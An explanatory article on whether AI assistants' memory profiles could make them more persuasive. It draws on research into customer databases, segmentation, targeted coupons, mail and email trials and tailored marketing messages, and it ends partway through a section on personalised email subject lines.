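# Personalised persuasion by AI assistants: what customer segmentation and targeted marketing show

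## Customer databases, assistant memory and what tailoring has to achieve

Personalised persuasion means fitting a message to the person who receives it, in the hope that it will change what they think or do more than a generic message would. Companies have pursued it for decades through customer relationship management (CRM), which means recording each customer's dealings with the company and using the record to decide how to treat that customer. The term also covers the software and services used to do this, a market worth $34 billion in 1999 according to Winer (2001), *A Framework for Customer Relationship Management*.

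AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now keep their own records of users, carrying information from one conversation to the next in a persistent profile that both companies call memory. Both assistants use this profile to shape later replies. The companies present memory as a convenience because users don't have to repeat themselves. The same information could also be used to persuade them, and OpenAI already sells advertising inside ChatGPT. Whether such a profile makes an assistant more persuasive is an empirical question, and marketers have long studied a version of it using simpler records.

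### What a customer database holds

Winer's framework lists four kinds of information that a customer database should ideally contain. The first is the purchase history, with the price, product code and delivery date of each item. The second is a log of every contact between customer and company, from sales calls to service requests, whichever side started it. The third is descriptive information, such as age or industry, which helps analysts sort customers into groups. The fourth is a record of which customers received earlier marketing offers and which accepted them.

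Some companies gather all this far more easily than others. A bank deals with its customers directly and often, whereas a cereal maker sells through supermarkets and may never learn who eats the cereal. Kellogg's solution was to put 15-digit codes inside its boxes. Children could enter the codes on a website, along with some personal information, to qualify for free toys. Makers of durable goods relied on warranty cards, but only 20 to 30% of buyers sent them back.

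Even a company with plenty of data rarely has it in one place. The networking company 3Com had to build its customer database from 50 older ones. The problem persists in online retail, according to *Assess the Need for Customer Profile Unification*, a Salesforce training unit for users of its CRM software. A shopper may order from a website as a guest, phone the call centre about the delivery and later use a loyalty card in a shop. The company then holds an order with an email address, a support case with a phone number and a loyalty transaction with a card number, and its systems may not link them.

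Software joins such records by comparing identifiers. Matching on name alone would merge the records of different people who share a name. Microsoft's *Data unification best practices* gives an example with three records that have the same name. Records 1 and 2 also share a phone number, and records 2 and 3 share an email address. One rule joins records with the same name and phone number, and another joins records with the same name and email address. Together, the rules group all three records because record 2 matches both of the others.

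"Fuzzy" matching allows for typing errors. The software counts how many letters it must add, delete or change to turn one entry into the other, and compares that count with the entry's length. Turning "Frank" into the eight-letter "franklin" takes three added letters, so the pair scores (8 − 3)/8, or 0.625. That is high enough for Microsoft's medium setting of 60% but not for its high setting of 80%. When matching entries disagree on a detail, another rule chooses which version to keep. In a Salesforce example, Liz, Elizabeth and Eliza Berkeley share one email address, and the software creates a single profile with one first name.

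Matching rules that are too strict split one customer across several profiles, while rules that are too loose merge different people into one profile, which may not describe any of them. Placeholder entries are a known cause of wrong merges, since many unrelated customers may be listed under test@test.com.

With one record per customer, analysts can sort customers into segments, groups that the company treats alike because their records are similar. A long-established scheme uses recency (the time of the last purchase), frequency (the number of past purchases) and monetary value (the average amount per purchase). Fader, Hardie and Lee (2006), in *More than meets the eye*, applied it to 23,570 people who first bought from the online music shop CDNOW in early 1997. About half, 12,054 people, bought nothing more in the 78 weeks of data and formed their own segment. The researchers ranked the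 rest on each of the three measures and divided each ranking into thirds, which gave 27 more segments.

They then estimated how much an average customer in each segment would be worth to the shop after the data ended, from $4.40 for one-time buyers to $434.95 for those in the top third on all three measures. That top segment had 954 people, about 4% of the total, but accounted for nearly 38% of the expected future value. The three measures also interact, which a simple ranking would not show. A customer with seven repeat purchases, the last in week 35, had about the same expected value ($10) as a customer with a single repeat purchase in week 20. A year without a purchase may be normal for an occasional buyer, but a frequent buyer who stops has probably left.

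Fader and colleagues showed that, under the assumptions of their model, the three numbers contain all the information in a purchase history that is relevant to the forecast. A company using this method therefore needs to know very little about its customers, and nothing about why they buy.

### How an assistant's memory works

AI assistants run on large language models. A model composes each reply from the text in its input and by itself keeps nothing between conversations. For an assistant to remember something, other software has to store it and add it to the model's input later.

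Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared two ways of doing this. The simpler way is to resend the whole history of past conversations with every new question. This preserves every detail, but the operator pays for the length of the input each time. The alternative is to store facts:

- A small language model reads the past conversations in batches and writes out separate facts about the user.
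- Another program converts each fact into a list of 1,536 numbers, such that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers, and saves it in a database.
- When the user asks something new, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the 20 stored facts that lie closest to it.
- The model receives those facts together with the question, and answers.

In the longest of their tests, the system condensed histories of about 101,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) into an average of 2,909 tokens of facts, and passed about 1,046 tokens to the model with each question. The model answered 49% of the questions correctly from these facts, against 82% from the full history. On a different test, which concerned users' habits and preferences, the gap was only about 7 percentage points, so stable traits apparently survive compression better than the details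 of what somebody said and when. With a history of 100,000 tokens, using stored facts became cheaper than using the full history after about ten questions. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to build profiles, whatever else they intend to do with them.

What goes into the store depends on the instructions designers give the extracting model. The research system *MemBuilder* (2026) instructs its model to extract the user's name, occupation and location, as well as personality traits, values, close relationships, long-term goals, habits and major life events. One model entry describes a user as introverted, analytical and fond of deep conversation. In *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026), a model condenses the stored memories into a profile of three to five sentences, with instructions not to infer more than the memories support. The software uses this profile to interpret vague questions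 before it searches the store, so an early judgement about who the user is can affect which facts it later retrieves.

Commercial assistants combine these methods. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with short notes, which the system wrote mainly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats without being asked. A 2026 version updates memories as time passes, so it later records a planned visit to Singapore as a past one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. Depending on the user's plan and region, the system can also draw on files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The summary that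 users can inspect and correct leaves out some of what the system may use.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that an older version of Claude's memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new conversation, while the current version saves separate topics during the conversation. Subscribers can also have Claude search their old chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual users but excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

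An AI assistant turns raw records into a stored profile much as a marketing department does, but uses the profile differently. A marketer consults the database, chooses a message and sends it, in separate steps that colleagues can inspect. In an assistant, the profile is part of the input from which the model composes its answer, so it may influence any reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist of compatible parts, whereas with memory it takes account of the user's camera and housing and recommends a particular trigger by name. The second answer is clearly more helpful, but it is also a tailored product recommendation.

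### Targeting and tailoring, prediction and influence

A company can use customer records to choose who receives a message, which is targeting, or to change the message to suit each recipient, which is tailoring. Sending one identical email to its best customers would be targeting without tailoring. Winer observes that catalogue companies have long both targeted and tailored, by mailing the most profitable prospects and varying the catalogue between groups. The bookseller Borders tailored its emails when it pooled its customer data and told readers about forthcoming books that matched their interests.

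Tailoring matters more with an assistant, because the user has already opened the conversation and nobody needs to select an audience. Advertisers who buy space beside that conversation still need to select one. AI is not necessarily strongest at tailoring, however. Jake Teeny, a marketing scholar at Northwestern University, thinks AI is for now more useful for targeting advertisements than for personalising them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026).

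Tailoring is a loose term that covers both an email that opens with the customer's first name and one that makes a different argument to each customer. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, draw on an older taxonomy that separates such techniques. Content matching addresses whatever governs a person's behaviour, such as a particular doubt about a product. Contextualisation keeps the substance the same but frames it in terms familiar to the recipient, such as analogies from their job. These techniques differ enough that a trial of one is weak evidence about whether the other works.

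A second distinction, which marketers have often neglected, is between predicting what people will do and influencing it. The CDNOW forecasts identified the customers who would probably spend the most, but not which customers an email would sway. Winer noted that if the heaviest buyers already buy about as much as they ever will, a promotion may work better on the tier below them.

To measure what a message achieves, a company can choose some customers at random, called the holdout group, and send them nothing. The message's treatment effect is the difference between their behaviour and that of similar customers who received it. Suppose that 10% of loyal customers buy after receiving a coupon, compared with 9.8% of loyal customers in the holdout group. Among lapsed customers, the figures are 2% and 1%. The treatment effect is then 1 percentage point among lapsed customers and only 0.2 among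 loyal ones. Counting only purchases by people who received the coupon would make it look more effective among loyal customers, because they buy five times as often. Responsiveness, the size of the treatment effect for a particular person, therefore differs from the likelihood that the person buys anyway. A database that records who used a coupon doesn't contain responsiveness, because a sale is recorded the same way whether or not the coupon caused it.

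Rust and Verhoef (2005), in *Optimizing the marketing interventions mix in intermediate-term CRM*, built a model of how individual customers respond to marketing and compared it with common segmentation schemes, including segments based on recency, frequency and monetary value. Such segments work well for ranking customers by value, but the individual model was better at predicting how an intervention would change the profit from each customer.

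### The gain from tailoring

A tailored message can work and still be a waste of effort, if an ordinary one would have worked as well. The proper comparison is with the best single message that the sender could have sent to everybody. Let rᵢ(m) stand for the response of person i to message m, in a population of N people. The gain from perfect tailoring is then

G = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ rᵢ(m) − maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ(m)

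The first term is the average response when each person gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the average response when everyone gets the one message that works best across the whole population. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, measured a closely related gap in web search. They asked people which results they personally wanted for a given query, then compared rankings made for each individual with a ranking meant to satisfy everyone. The gap could be large, because a search for "CHI" might come from a financial analyst, a feng shui practitioner or a researcher in human-computer interaction.

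Persuasion may offer less room, as an invented example shows. A company has two segments of equal size and two messages, A and B.

| | Response to A | Response to B | Better message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 4% | 2% | A |
| Segment 2 | 3% | 3.5% | B |
| Everyone | 3.5% | 2.75% | A |

Message A is the best single message to send to everyone and yields 3.5%. Perfect tailoring sends A to segment 1 and B to segment 2, for an average of 3.75%, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. People who would have bought without any message don't change this gain, because they are counted in both percentages and cancel out.

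Now suppose the company sends the wrong message to 20% of each segment. Segment 1 responds at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6%, and segment 2 at 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4%. The average is 3.5%, the same as when everyone received message A, which required no data. Tailoring that is 80% accurate therefore gains nothing, and less accurate tailoring does worse than sending everyone A. A wrong message lowers the response rate by 2 percentage points in segment 1 but by only half a point in segment 2, so it makes sense to send B only to people who very probably belong to segment 2.

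Language models make it easy to write many messages, even a new one for each person, and this wider choice raises the first term of the formula. But the same models can also help find a better common message, which raises the second term, so easier writing does not by itself guarantee a larger gap between the two.

### Four conditions

Tailoring can beat the best common message only if the data are true of the person. Data become inaccurate when software merges two customers' records or when a profile goes out of date. OpenAI gives an example of an outdated profile, in which a user asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore, although their trip there is over. Such errors lead to false personalisation, in which a message is tailored to a profile that does not fit the reader. A mistaken belief that somebody is introverted or anxious about money is harder to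 notice than a restaurant tip for the wrong city, and may go uncorrected for a long time.

Accurate data helps with tailoring only if people differ in which message works best on them, not just in how strongly they respond. If segment 2 in the example had responded to B at 2.9%, A would have been the better message for everyone and the gain from tailoring would have been zero, however different the segments were in other ways. Evidence on this point varies by field. Rust and Verhoef found that efforts to build a relationship worked better on loyal customers, while calls to immediate action worked better on the rest, which is the kind of reversal tailoring needs. In politics, *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) summarises earlier research as showing that advertisements have small and uniform effects. If that is right, even detailed data about each voter would do little to help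 a campaign choose which advertisement to show them.

Where such differences do exist, the sender still has to learn which message suits whom. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message, so the answer has to come from experiments on large groups of similar people. To distinguish a response of 3.75% from one of 3.5% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the company in the example would need nearly 90,000 people in each of two groups. Surveys of attitudes can use fewer people, and American political campaigns run many of them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. An assistant that tailors its words to one user in a one-off conversation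 has no such comparison group unless its operator arranges one. Otherwise it depends on what the model learned in training about what persuades people of a given type.

Finally, the recipient's reaction to tailoring must not cancel out the gain. Teeny warns that a message can backfire if it feels invasive, and Yazan and colleagues found a penalty of some kind in an experiment with 407 people. Participants read an expert recommendation about a flood barrier in a fictional city, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. In some versions the assistant said it would explain things in terms of the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. The version with a neutral tone and no such framing shifted participants' confidence the most, although their final decisions did not differ detectably between versions. All versions used the same arguments, so the result concerns familiar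 framing and does not show what happens when an assistant picks a different argument for each person.

Knowing that a message is tailored does not always protect people either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed participants political advertisements matched to their personality, with and without a pop-up warning. Across three studies, the matched advertisements remained more persuasive than unmatched ones even when the warning appeared.

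## Grocery coupons and retail mailings: what purchase records predict

Grocery coupons can show how much money customer records are worth. A manufacturer can give every household the same discount, called a blanket coupon, or use customer records to set a discount for each household. The value of the records is the extra revenue from setting discounts individually. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) calculates this value for several kinds of record. The blanket coupon corresponds to the best single message in the formula for the gain from tailoring, although coupons tailor the price rather than the argument.

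The researchers used scanner data, which supermarket tills collect from a panel of households over many shopping trips. The data covered each household's demographic details and past purchases, as well as shop conditions at the time, such as prices and promotions. They worked out how well a marketer could set coupons with only part of this information. In one case, the marketer knew only the household's current purchase, the only information used by the most popular electronic coupon systems of the time. In another, the marketer knew which products the household had chosen in the past, but not the prices it had faced.

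Coupons based on a single known purchase produced a gain 50% larger than a blanket coupon's, and even a fairly short purchase history raised the gain to 2.5 times the blanket coupon's. If a blanket coupon brought in an extra $1,000, these targeted coupons would bring in $1,500 and $2,500 respectively. Demographic details added little, as Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) noted in *Optimal Price Targeting* when they returned to the question with newer data.

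Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby simulated their coupon offers, and no household received one. They fitted a statistical model to past purchases and used it both to choose each household's coupon and to predict the revenue, so their revenue figures are only as reliable as the model.

### From a few purchases to an estimate

Scanner data cover many households but contain little about each one. Rossi and Allenby (2003) report in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that there are rarely more than 20 observations per household in a product category, and that the most common observation is no purchase. Many households never try some of the brands. Nobody can tell from such a household's record alone whether a small discount would persuade it to buy one of those brands or whether no discount would be large enough.

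Hierarchical Bayesian models deal with this by borrowing information from other households. For coupons, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Each household has its own set of numbers, which describe how much it likes each brand and how strongly it reacts to price. A formula turns these numbers and the current prices into the probability that the household buys each brand.
2. The model treats the households' numbers as spread around an average. The average can differ between, say, large and small families, and this is where demographics come in.
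3. The analyst estimates the average and the spread from all households together.
4. The model then combines this general picture with each household's own purchases. With few purchases, the household's estimate stays close to the average, and as purchases accumulate it moves towards what the household's own record suggests.
5. For each possible coupon, the analyst calculates the expected profit from that household, allowing for the remaining uncertainty, and picks the most profitable one.

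The fourth step is easiest to see in a simplified version, in which each purchase gives a noisy measurement of a household's price sensitivity. The estimate is then a weighted average:

estimate = w × (household's own average) + (1 − w) × (general average), where w = V / (V + s²/n)

Here V is the variance in price sensitivity between households, s² is the variance of the noise in one measurement, and n is the number of measurements. Suppose the general average is 2, while one household's purchases suggest a sensitivity of 6. If V is 1 and s² is 8, two purchases give the household's own record a weight of 0.2 and produce an estimate of 2.8. After 24 purchases, the weight is 0.75 and the estimate is 5. Real purchases are choices between brands, not measurements on a scale, so the calculation needs computer simulation, but the estimate is still pulled towards the average in the same way.

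The formula also helps explain why demographics can matter so little. For a household with no recorded purchases, w is zero, and the best available estimate is the average for households like it. Demographics improve this starting estimate. But if households with the same income and family size still differ widely in their tastes, V is large and even a few purchases outweigh the starting estimate.

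Rossi and Allenby point out that the usual version of the model, which assumes a bell-shaped spread of tastes, pulls estimates for the most unusual households especially strongly towards the average. A household with odd preferences will therefore look more ordinary than it is until it has a long purchase record. They also warn against treating each household's estimate as certain, which makes personalised coupons look more profitable than they are.

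### Checking the coupons against real purchases

Smith and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the 1996 calculation, which used the same model to choose the coupons and to score them. They analysed mayonnaise purchases by 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, between January 2011 and October 2012. The households made 95,949 shopping trips but bought mayonnaise only 3,394 times, or about six times each. The researchers fitted several models to the first 15 months of data and used each one to decide which households should get Hellmann's mayonnaise at a discounted $3.00 and which should pay the regular $4.79. They then scored these decisions on what the same households bought in the last seven months.

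The scoring relied on the shops' ordinary price changes. Suppose a household made ten trips in the scoring period, eight at the regular price and two at the discount. If a model recommended the discount for this household, the researchers counted only the profit from the two discount trips, then divided it by 0.2, the share of trips with a discount, to scale it up to all ten. If the model recommended the regular price, they used the other eight trips and divided by 0.8. The score came from actual purchases at the recommended price and did not depend on any model's predictions.

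The hierarchical models earned between 13% and 16.7% more profit than a blanket coupon. Results for machine-learning methods such as neural networks and decision trees ranged from a 14.9% gain to a 30.7% loss, depending largely on the data used. Purchase histories improved results greatly. Demographics made only a small difference, even though Smith and colleagues used 15 demographic variables, including the number of dogs, cats and televisions in the home, compared with five in the 1996 study. Several of the machine-learning models did worse than the blanket coupon when demographics were the only data distinguishing households.

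The 1996 figure of "2.5 times" compares only the profits added by each type of coupon, whereas the newer figure of 16.7% compares total profits. Suppose a company earns $100 without coupons and $110 with a blanket coupon. Targeted coupons with 2.5 times the gain would bring the total to $125, which is about 14% more than $110.

Smith and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy in predicting purchases had almost no correlation with the profit from its coupons. The households bought no mayonnaise on about 96% of their trips, so a model that always predicted "no purchase" would nearly always be right. But it would be useless for deciding who should get a discount, because that requires estimating how a household's behaviour changes with the price.

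The newer study is also limited because it used discounts open to every shopper, with advertising and special displays, in place of coupons that only some households would receive. It also counted only profit on the day, and a household that stocks up at $3.00 may skip its next purchase at $4.79. Still, in two studies some 25 years apart, with different ways of scoring the coupons, purchases were a much better guide than demographics. This is probably because prices change from week to week, so a purchase history also records how a household responded to different prices. One retired couple may buy Hellmann's at any price while another with the same income waits for a discount, and only their purchases would show this difference.

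### Mail and email for different customers

Coupons are one of several marketing tools, and a customer who responds to one tool may ignore another. Rust and Verhoef, whose individual-level model outperformed common segmentation schemes, found that customers differed greatly in how they responded to marketing, and that the pattern of these differences changed from one type of intervention to the next. A company therefore can't rank its customers once by receptiveness and use that ranking for everything. Valenti, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct mail to prospects and email to current customers?* that calls to immediate action worked less well on loyal customers, perhaps because these customers already had as many financial services as they were likely to buy.

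Valenti and colleagues estimated the effects of mail and email for the cosmetics retailer L'Occitane, first from its past records and then from a randomised trial.

The retailer usually sent catalogues and other printed mail, its most expensive form of marketing, to its better customers. In a survey of 351 marketing managers, 46% thought that the most expensive marketing should go to the most valuable customers. To test whether this was wise, Valenti and colleagues took four years of purchases by 84,110 customers in six countries and segmented the customers by the recency, frequency, monetary value and regularity of their purchases. Two further segments held people with no recent purchases: prospects, who had shown interest but never bought, and dormant customers, who had not bought for at least two years. The emails and printed mail usually had the same content, so the study compared channels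 rather than messages.

The researchers expressed their results as elasticities, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1% increase in mail or email. In the past records, printed mail increased shop sales to prospects but had no clear effect on other segments. Emails appeared to increase online sales to medium- and high-value customers, though the evidence was weaker.

The trial took place in Italy between July and November 2017, with 122,394 customers whom the retailer could reach both by post and by email. The researchers assigned customers within each segment at random to receive only emails, only printed mail, both or neither. It confirmed the result for prospects but not the one for email:

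| | Elasticity in past records, six countries | Elasticity in the Italian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Printed mail to prospects | 0.164 (shop sales) | 0.132 |
| Email to medium-value customers | 0.432 (online sales, weak evidence) | No detectable effect |
| Email to high-value customers | 0.478 (online sales, weak evidence) | No detectable effect |
| Extra effect of combining mail and email, medium-value customers | No detectable effect | 0.011 |

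This mismatch matters for the study's best-known figure, a projected 13.5% increase in revenue. Valenti and colleagues used the elasticities from the past records to calculate how much one more email or mailing would bring in from each segment. For example, if a segment received 1,000 mailings and spent €50,000, an elasticity of 0.164 would make one more mailing worth 0.164 × €50, or €8.20. The researchers then reallocated the messages to the segments where each would earn the most, keeping the total number of emails and mailings the same. Most of the printed mail went to prospects. Multiplying the value per message by the number of messages moved gave a projected €340,000 in extra sales.

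About a third of that sum came from changing who received emails, and in the trial emails alone had no measurable effect on any segment. The calculation also assumes that printed mail would keep its effect on prospects when the retailer sent them far more of it. When the researchers repeated the exercise with estimates from the trial, the projected increase fell to 6.5%. They describe this as the actual increase in the experiment, but it is also a calculation, because no group in the trial received either the retailer's usual marketing mix or the proposed one.

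Valenti and colleagues also analysed the records of 23,891 customers of an American clothing retailer, and projected a revenue increase of 9.3%. The effects again varied by segment, but in a different pattern. Emails increased shop sales among prospects and dormant customers, while printed mail worked only on dormant customers. A rule such as "send catalogues to prospects" may therefore hold for one retailer and fail for another, even when both sort their customers in the same way.

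The trial's clearest result was that prospects, who had no purchase history with L'Occitane, were the only segment that responded to printed mail on its own. The purchase records were useful largely because they showed the retailer which customers it could stop sending catalogues to. The study can't show whether demographic data would have helped, because neither retailer had any.

### Persuading book buyers to use more channels

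Customers who buy through several channels, such as shops and a website, tend to spend more. This may be because keen customers are more likely to use every channel, so getting people to use more channels might not raise a retailer's profits. In *Can Marketing Campaigns Induce Multichannel Buying and More Profitable Customers?*, Montaguti, Neslin and Valentini (2016) ran a randomised trial to test whether a campaign could get customers to use more channels, and which kind of campaign would do it.

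An earlier version of the study, *Creare Consumatori Multicanale ed Aumentare la Profittabilità della Customer Base* (2014), describes the trial in detail. A European bookseller offered the same books at the same prices in shops, by mail order, by phone and online. The researchers randomly assigned people who had recently joined to one of four campaigns or to a control group that received only the usual catalogue. People in the campaigns also received a card shortly before the catalogue, twice in early 2011. The card either explained the benefits of buying through several channels or praised the company's range, service and special offers. Each message was sent both with and without three discount coupons. With the multichannel message, each coupon was valid in a different channel. The company tracked purchases until January 2012.

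Only the multichannel message without coupons led more people to use several channels. The version with coupons, which gave customers a financial reason to follow its advice, had no detectable effect overall, and may even have discouraged customers who were likely to try other channels anyway. A follow-up analysis in the 2016 paper suggests that the message without coupons worked better because it left customers feeling less pushed and more in control of how they shopped.

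The effect was not large, and the evidence for it in the 2014 version was modest. It was statistically significant at the 5% level in the fullest analysis but only at the 10% level in simpler ones. With four campaigns to test, the chance of at least one passing the 10% threshold by luck would be roughly one in three. The claim about profit rests on weaker evidence than the trial. Montaguti and colleagues found that customers who used several channels were more profitable than similar customers who didn't, but they could match customers only on characteristics in the records. An unrecorded change, such as a new passion for reading, might lead someone both to buy more books and to start buying them in more places.

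The trial also made it possible to check directly whether purchase records could identify the people a campaign would influence. Using data on customers who had joined a year earlier, Montaguti and colleagues built a score for how likely each new customer was to start using several channels without encouragement, and it predicted this well. They concluded that the successful message worked especially well on customers with low scores, and advised the retailer to target them. However, the estimated difference in the message's effect between low and high scorers was much smaller than its margin of error, so the trial doesn't really show that the score could identify who would respond. Companies that want to know who will respond have to estimate responsiveness itself, using trials designed for that purpose.

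The bookseller's records held little information about which customers would respond to which message. A few purchases can reveal a lot about how a household will react to a coupon, because shoppers face new prices all the time and tills record how they respond. To learn which arguments work on a customer, a company would likewise have to vary its arguments and record each person's reactions. The bookseller had never before tried to persuade its customers to change channels, so its database contained no reactions to that argument.

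## Letters, emails and web advertisements: changing the message for the recipient

Other companies have tested the wording itself by choosing at random who gets a tailored message and who gets a generic one. These trials are the closest marketing precedent for an assistant that adjusts its words to each user. A tailored message may be more relevant because it mentions products or arguments that suit the reader. It may also attract more attention, for instance by including the reader's name, even if the rest is no more relevant. Both effects should raise the response rate. But the message may also reveal how much the sender knows and make the reader feel watched, which should lower the rate. The response rate shows only the net result of these effects.

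### Cover letters for history readers and music lovers

Malthouse and Elsner (2006), in *Customisation with crossed-basis sub-segmentation*, tested tailored letters at a German company that sold surplus books, music and films, mostly by catalogue. Every catalogue it mailed on 14 September 2004 came with a cover letter. The researchers segmented customers in two ways to tailor the letters.

The first segmentation grouped customers by how recently and how often they had bought. It separated recent first-time buyers, recent repeat buyers, customers who had last bought one to two years earlier, and customers who had bought nothing for more than two years. The second grouped customers by what they had bought. The researchers counted each customer's purchases in 67 product categories and condensed the counts into 12 interests, such as science or classical music, by finding categories that the same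 people tended to buy. A clustering program then grouped customers with similar interests into seven segments, including "Mostly History" and "Mostly Music".

The first segmentation determined the letter's introduction, and the second determined its description of the company and its recommendations. History buyers received recommendations for several history titles and read that the company had long specialised in scholarly history books. Music buyers read about its growing selection of CDs. Combining four introductions with seven main texts produced 28 different letters. In the generic letter, the company thanked customers for their business and recommended bestsellers.

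The first trial covered customers who had bought at least six different items, 96,601 people by the paper's count. The second covered 2,223 customers who had bought fewer. Both counts omit one of the interest segments. Malthouse and Elsner reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a response to the tailored letter with the odds for the generic one. The last column of the table converts these into response rates, assuming that 5% of customers would respond to the generic letter.

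| Customers | Odds ratio | Response to tailored letter, if 5% respond to the generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Recent first-time buyers | 1.23 | 6.1% |
| Recent repeat buyers | 1.07 (no detectable effect) | 5.3% |
| Last purchase 1–2 years ago | 1.05 (no detectable effect) | 5.2% |
| Last purchase over 2 years ago | 1.54 | 7.5% |
| Fewer than six items bought (second trial) | 1.51 | 7.4% |

The result for customers with short purchase histories is surprising because the company was partly guessing their interests. Someone who had bought a single history book might receive the letter for history enthusiasts. An earlier paper on customised offers had predicted that such a guess would do better than a generic offer if the customer trusted the company. The trial supports this prediction, though the result was only just significant at the 5% level.

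A third trial raises doubts about why the letters worked. It covered 35,970 customers in a segment called "Low Interests", who had bought at least six items but showed no distinctive taste. A random third received the generic letter, another third received the letter for their own segment, and the rest received the letter for their second-closest segment. Both tailored letters did better than the generic one, with odds ratios of 1.19 and 1.18, and there was no detectable difference between them. If a letter meant for another segment works equally well, the benefit may come from having a definite theme, which requires no customer data. The test was mild, however, because the other segment was the second-best fit and not a random choice.

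The generic letter may also not have been the best single message, because the company never tried sending another one, such as the history letter, to everyone. The trials compared whole letters, so they can't show which part mattered. For example, customers who had bought nothing for years may have responded to an introduction that suited lapsed customers, regardless of which books followed.

The tailored letters brought in more orders, but the average order was no larger. *Effectiveness of Retargeted Direct Mailing* (Vafainia, Breugelmans and Bijmolt, 2021) reports the same pattern among customers of Dutch opticians. Mailings timed by each customer's last purchase made another purchase more likely but did not increase the amount spent. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because the study compared customers of opticians that used such mailings with similar customers of opticians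 that did not.

### Typical and untypical members of a segment

A letter written for history enthusiasts suits the average member of that segment, but some members will be far from average. *Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization* (Iyengar, Park and Sisodia, 2026) examines whether tailoring by segment works better on typical members than on atypical ones.

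Researchers worked with a large Asian retailer of outdoor clothing and equipment. The retailer represents each customer as an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from purchases and other data so that customers who behave alike get similar lists. A clustering program uses these lists to sort customers into Top, Middle and Bottom segments by value.

Prototypicality is how typical a customer is of their segment. To measure it, the researchers averaged the lists of everyone in the segment to find its centre, c, and calculated the distance from each customer's own list, xᵢ, to that centre:

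dᵢ = ‖xᵢ − c‖

They then rescaled the distances so that the most typical customer in each segment scored 0 and the least typical scored 1.

In summer 2024 the retailer sent text messages to 96,716 people who had bought something in the previous year. Each message showed one product and offered $20 off purchases of $100 or more. The wording and the product varied at random. The wording was either "Recommended for you" with a line written for the customer's segment, or a neutral phrase such as "Check this out". The product was either picked by the retailer's recommendation system, which used the customer's purchase history, or drawn at random from a list of bestsellers.

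On average, the "for you" wording had no detectable effect on whether people bought anything during the two-week campaign. In the Top segment, however, the effect depended on how typical the customer was. The published estimates imply the following chances of a purchase:

| Top-segment customer | Distance score | Neutral wording | "For you" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| More typical than average | 0.23 | 30% | 40% |
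| Average | 0.40 | 33% | 37% |
| Less typical than average | 0.57 | 36% | 33% |

The first and last rows are one standard deviation from the average. The estimated effect changes from positive to negative at a score of 0.5, so it was positive for most Top customers. Age, gender, length of membership and distance from the average of the whole customer base did not reliably predict which customers would respond well.

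These results come from the Top segment, which contained only 1.6% of the sample, or about 1,500 people. Most of them received the "for you" wording with a product from the recommendation system, and each of the other three versions reached fewer than 200 Top customers. In the Middle segment, the estimated effect was reversed. Untypical customers responded better to the "for you" wording, although that result was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tailoring generally works best on typical people.

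Iyengar and colleagues explain the pattern in the Top segment by the expectations that the words "for you" create. In their model, a customer's reaction to a message is

U = m + S × [k − max(τ − m, 0)]

Here m is how well the product fits the customer, S is 1 if the message claims to be personal and 0 if it doesn't, k is the pleasure of being recognised, and τ is the fit that a personal claim leads the customer to expect. Such a claim can lower the customer's reaction if the product fits poorly, even though it raises the reaction to a good fit. Suppose k is 1 and τ is 5. A product with a fit of 6 produces a reaction of 6 under neutral wording and 7 under "for you" wording. With a fit of 3, the neutral message produces a reaction of 3, but the personal one produces 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

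Some of the findings support this explanation. Under neutral wording, products from the recommendation system sold no more than bestsellers, so better matching alone achieved little. Results were similar when a random bestseller carried the "for you" wording, though the evidence was weaker and the pattern was clear only among customers who often bought niche products, for whom a bestseller was likely to be a poor match. Telling these customers that a bestseller was "for you" would be false personalisation, a problem that also affects AI-written appeals.

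But the researchers did not measure disappointment, and the "for you" messages to top customers also included a line absent from the neutral version, telling them they could "move seamlessly between trekking and everyday life". Untypical customers may have disliked this line, whatever they expected of the product. The wording had no effect on how much buyers spent, and the gains had largely disappeared in the four weeks after the campaign.

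### A name in the subject line

The simplest tailoring adds a personal detail to an otherwise unchanged message. Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, tested this in randomised experiments with three organisations and millions of recipients. According to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*, the organisations were an online test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University.

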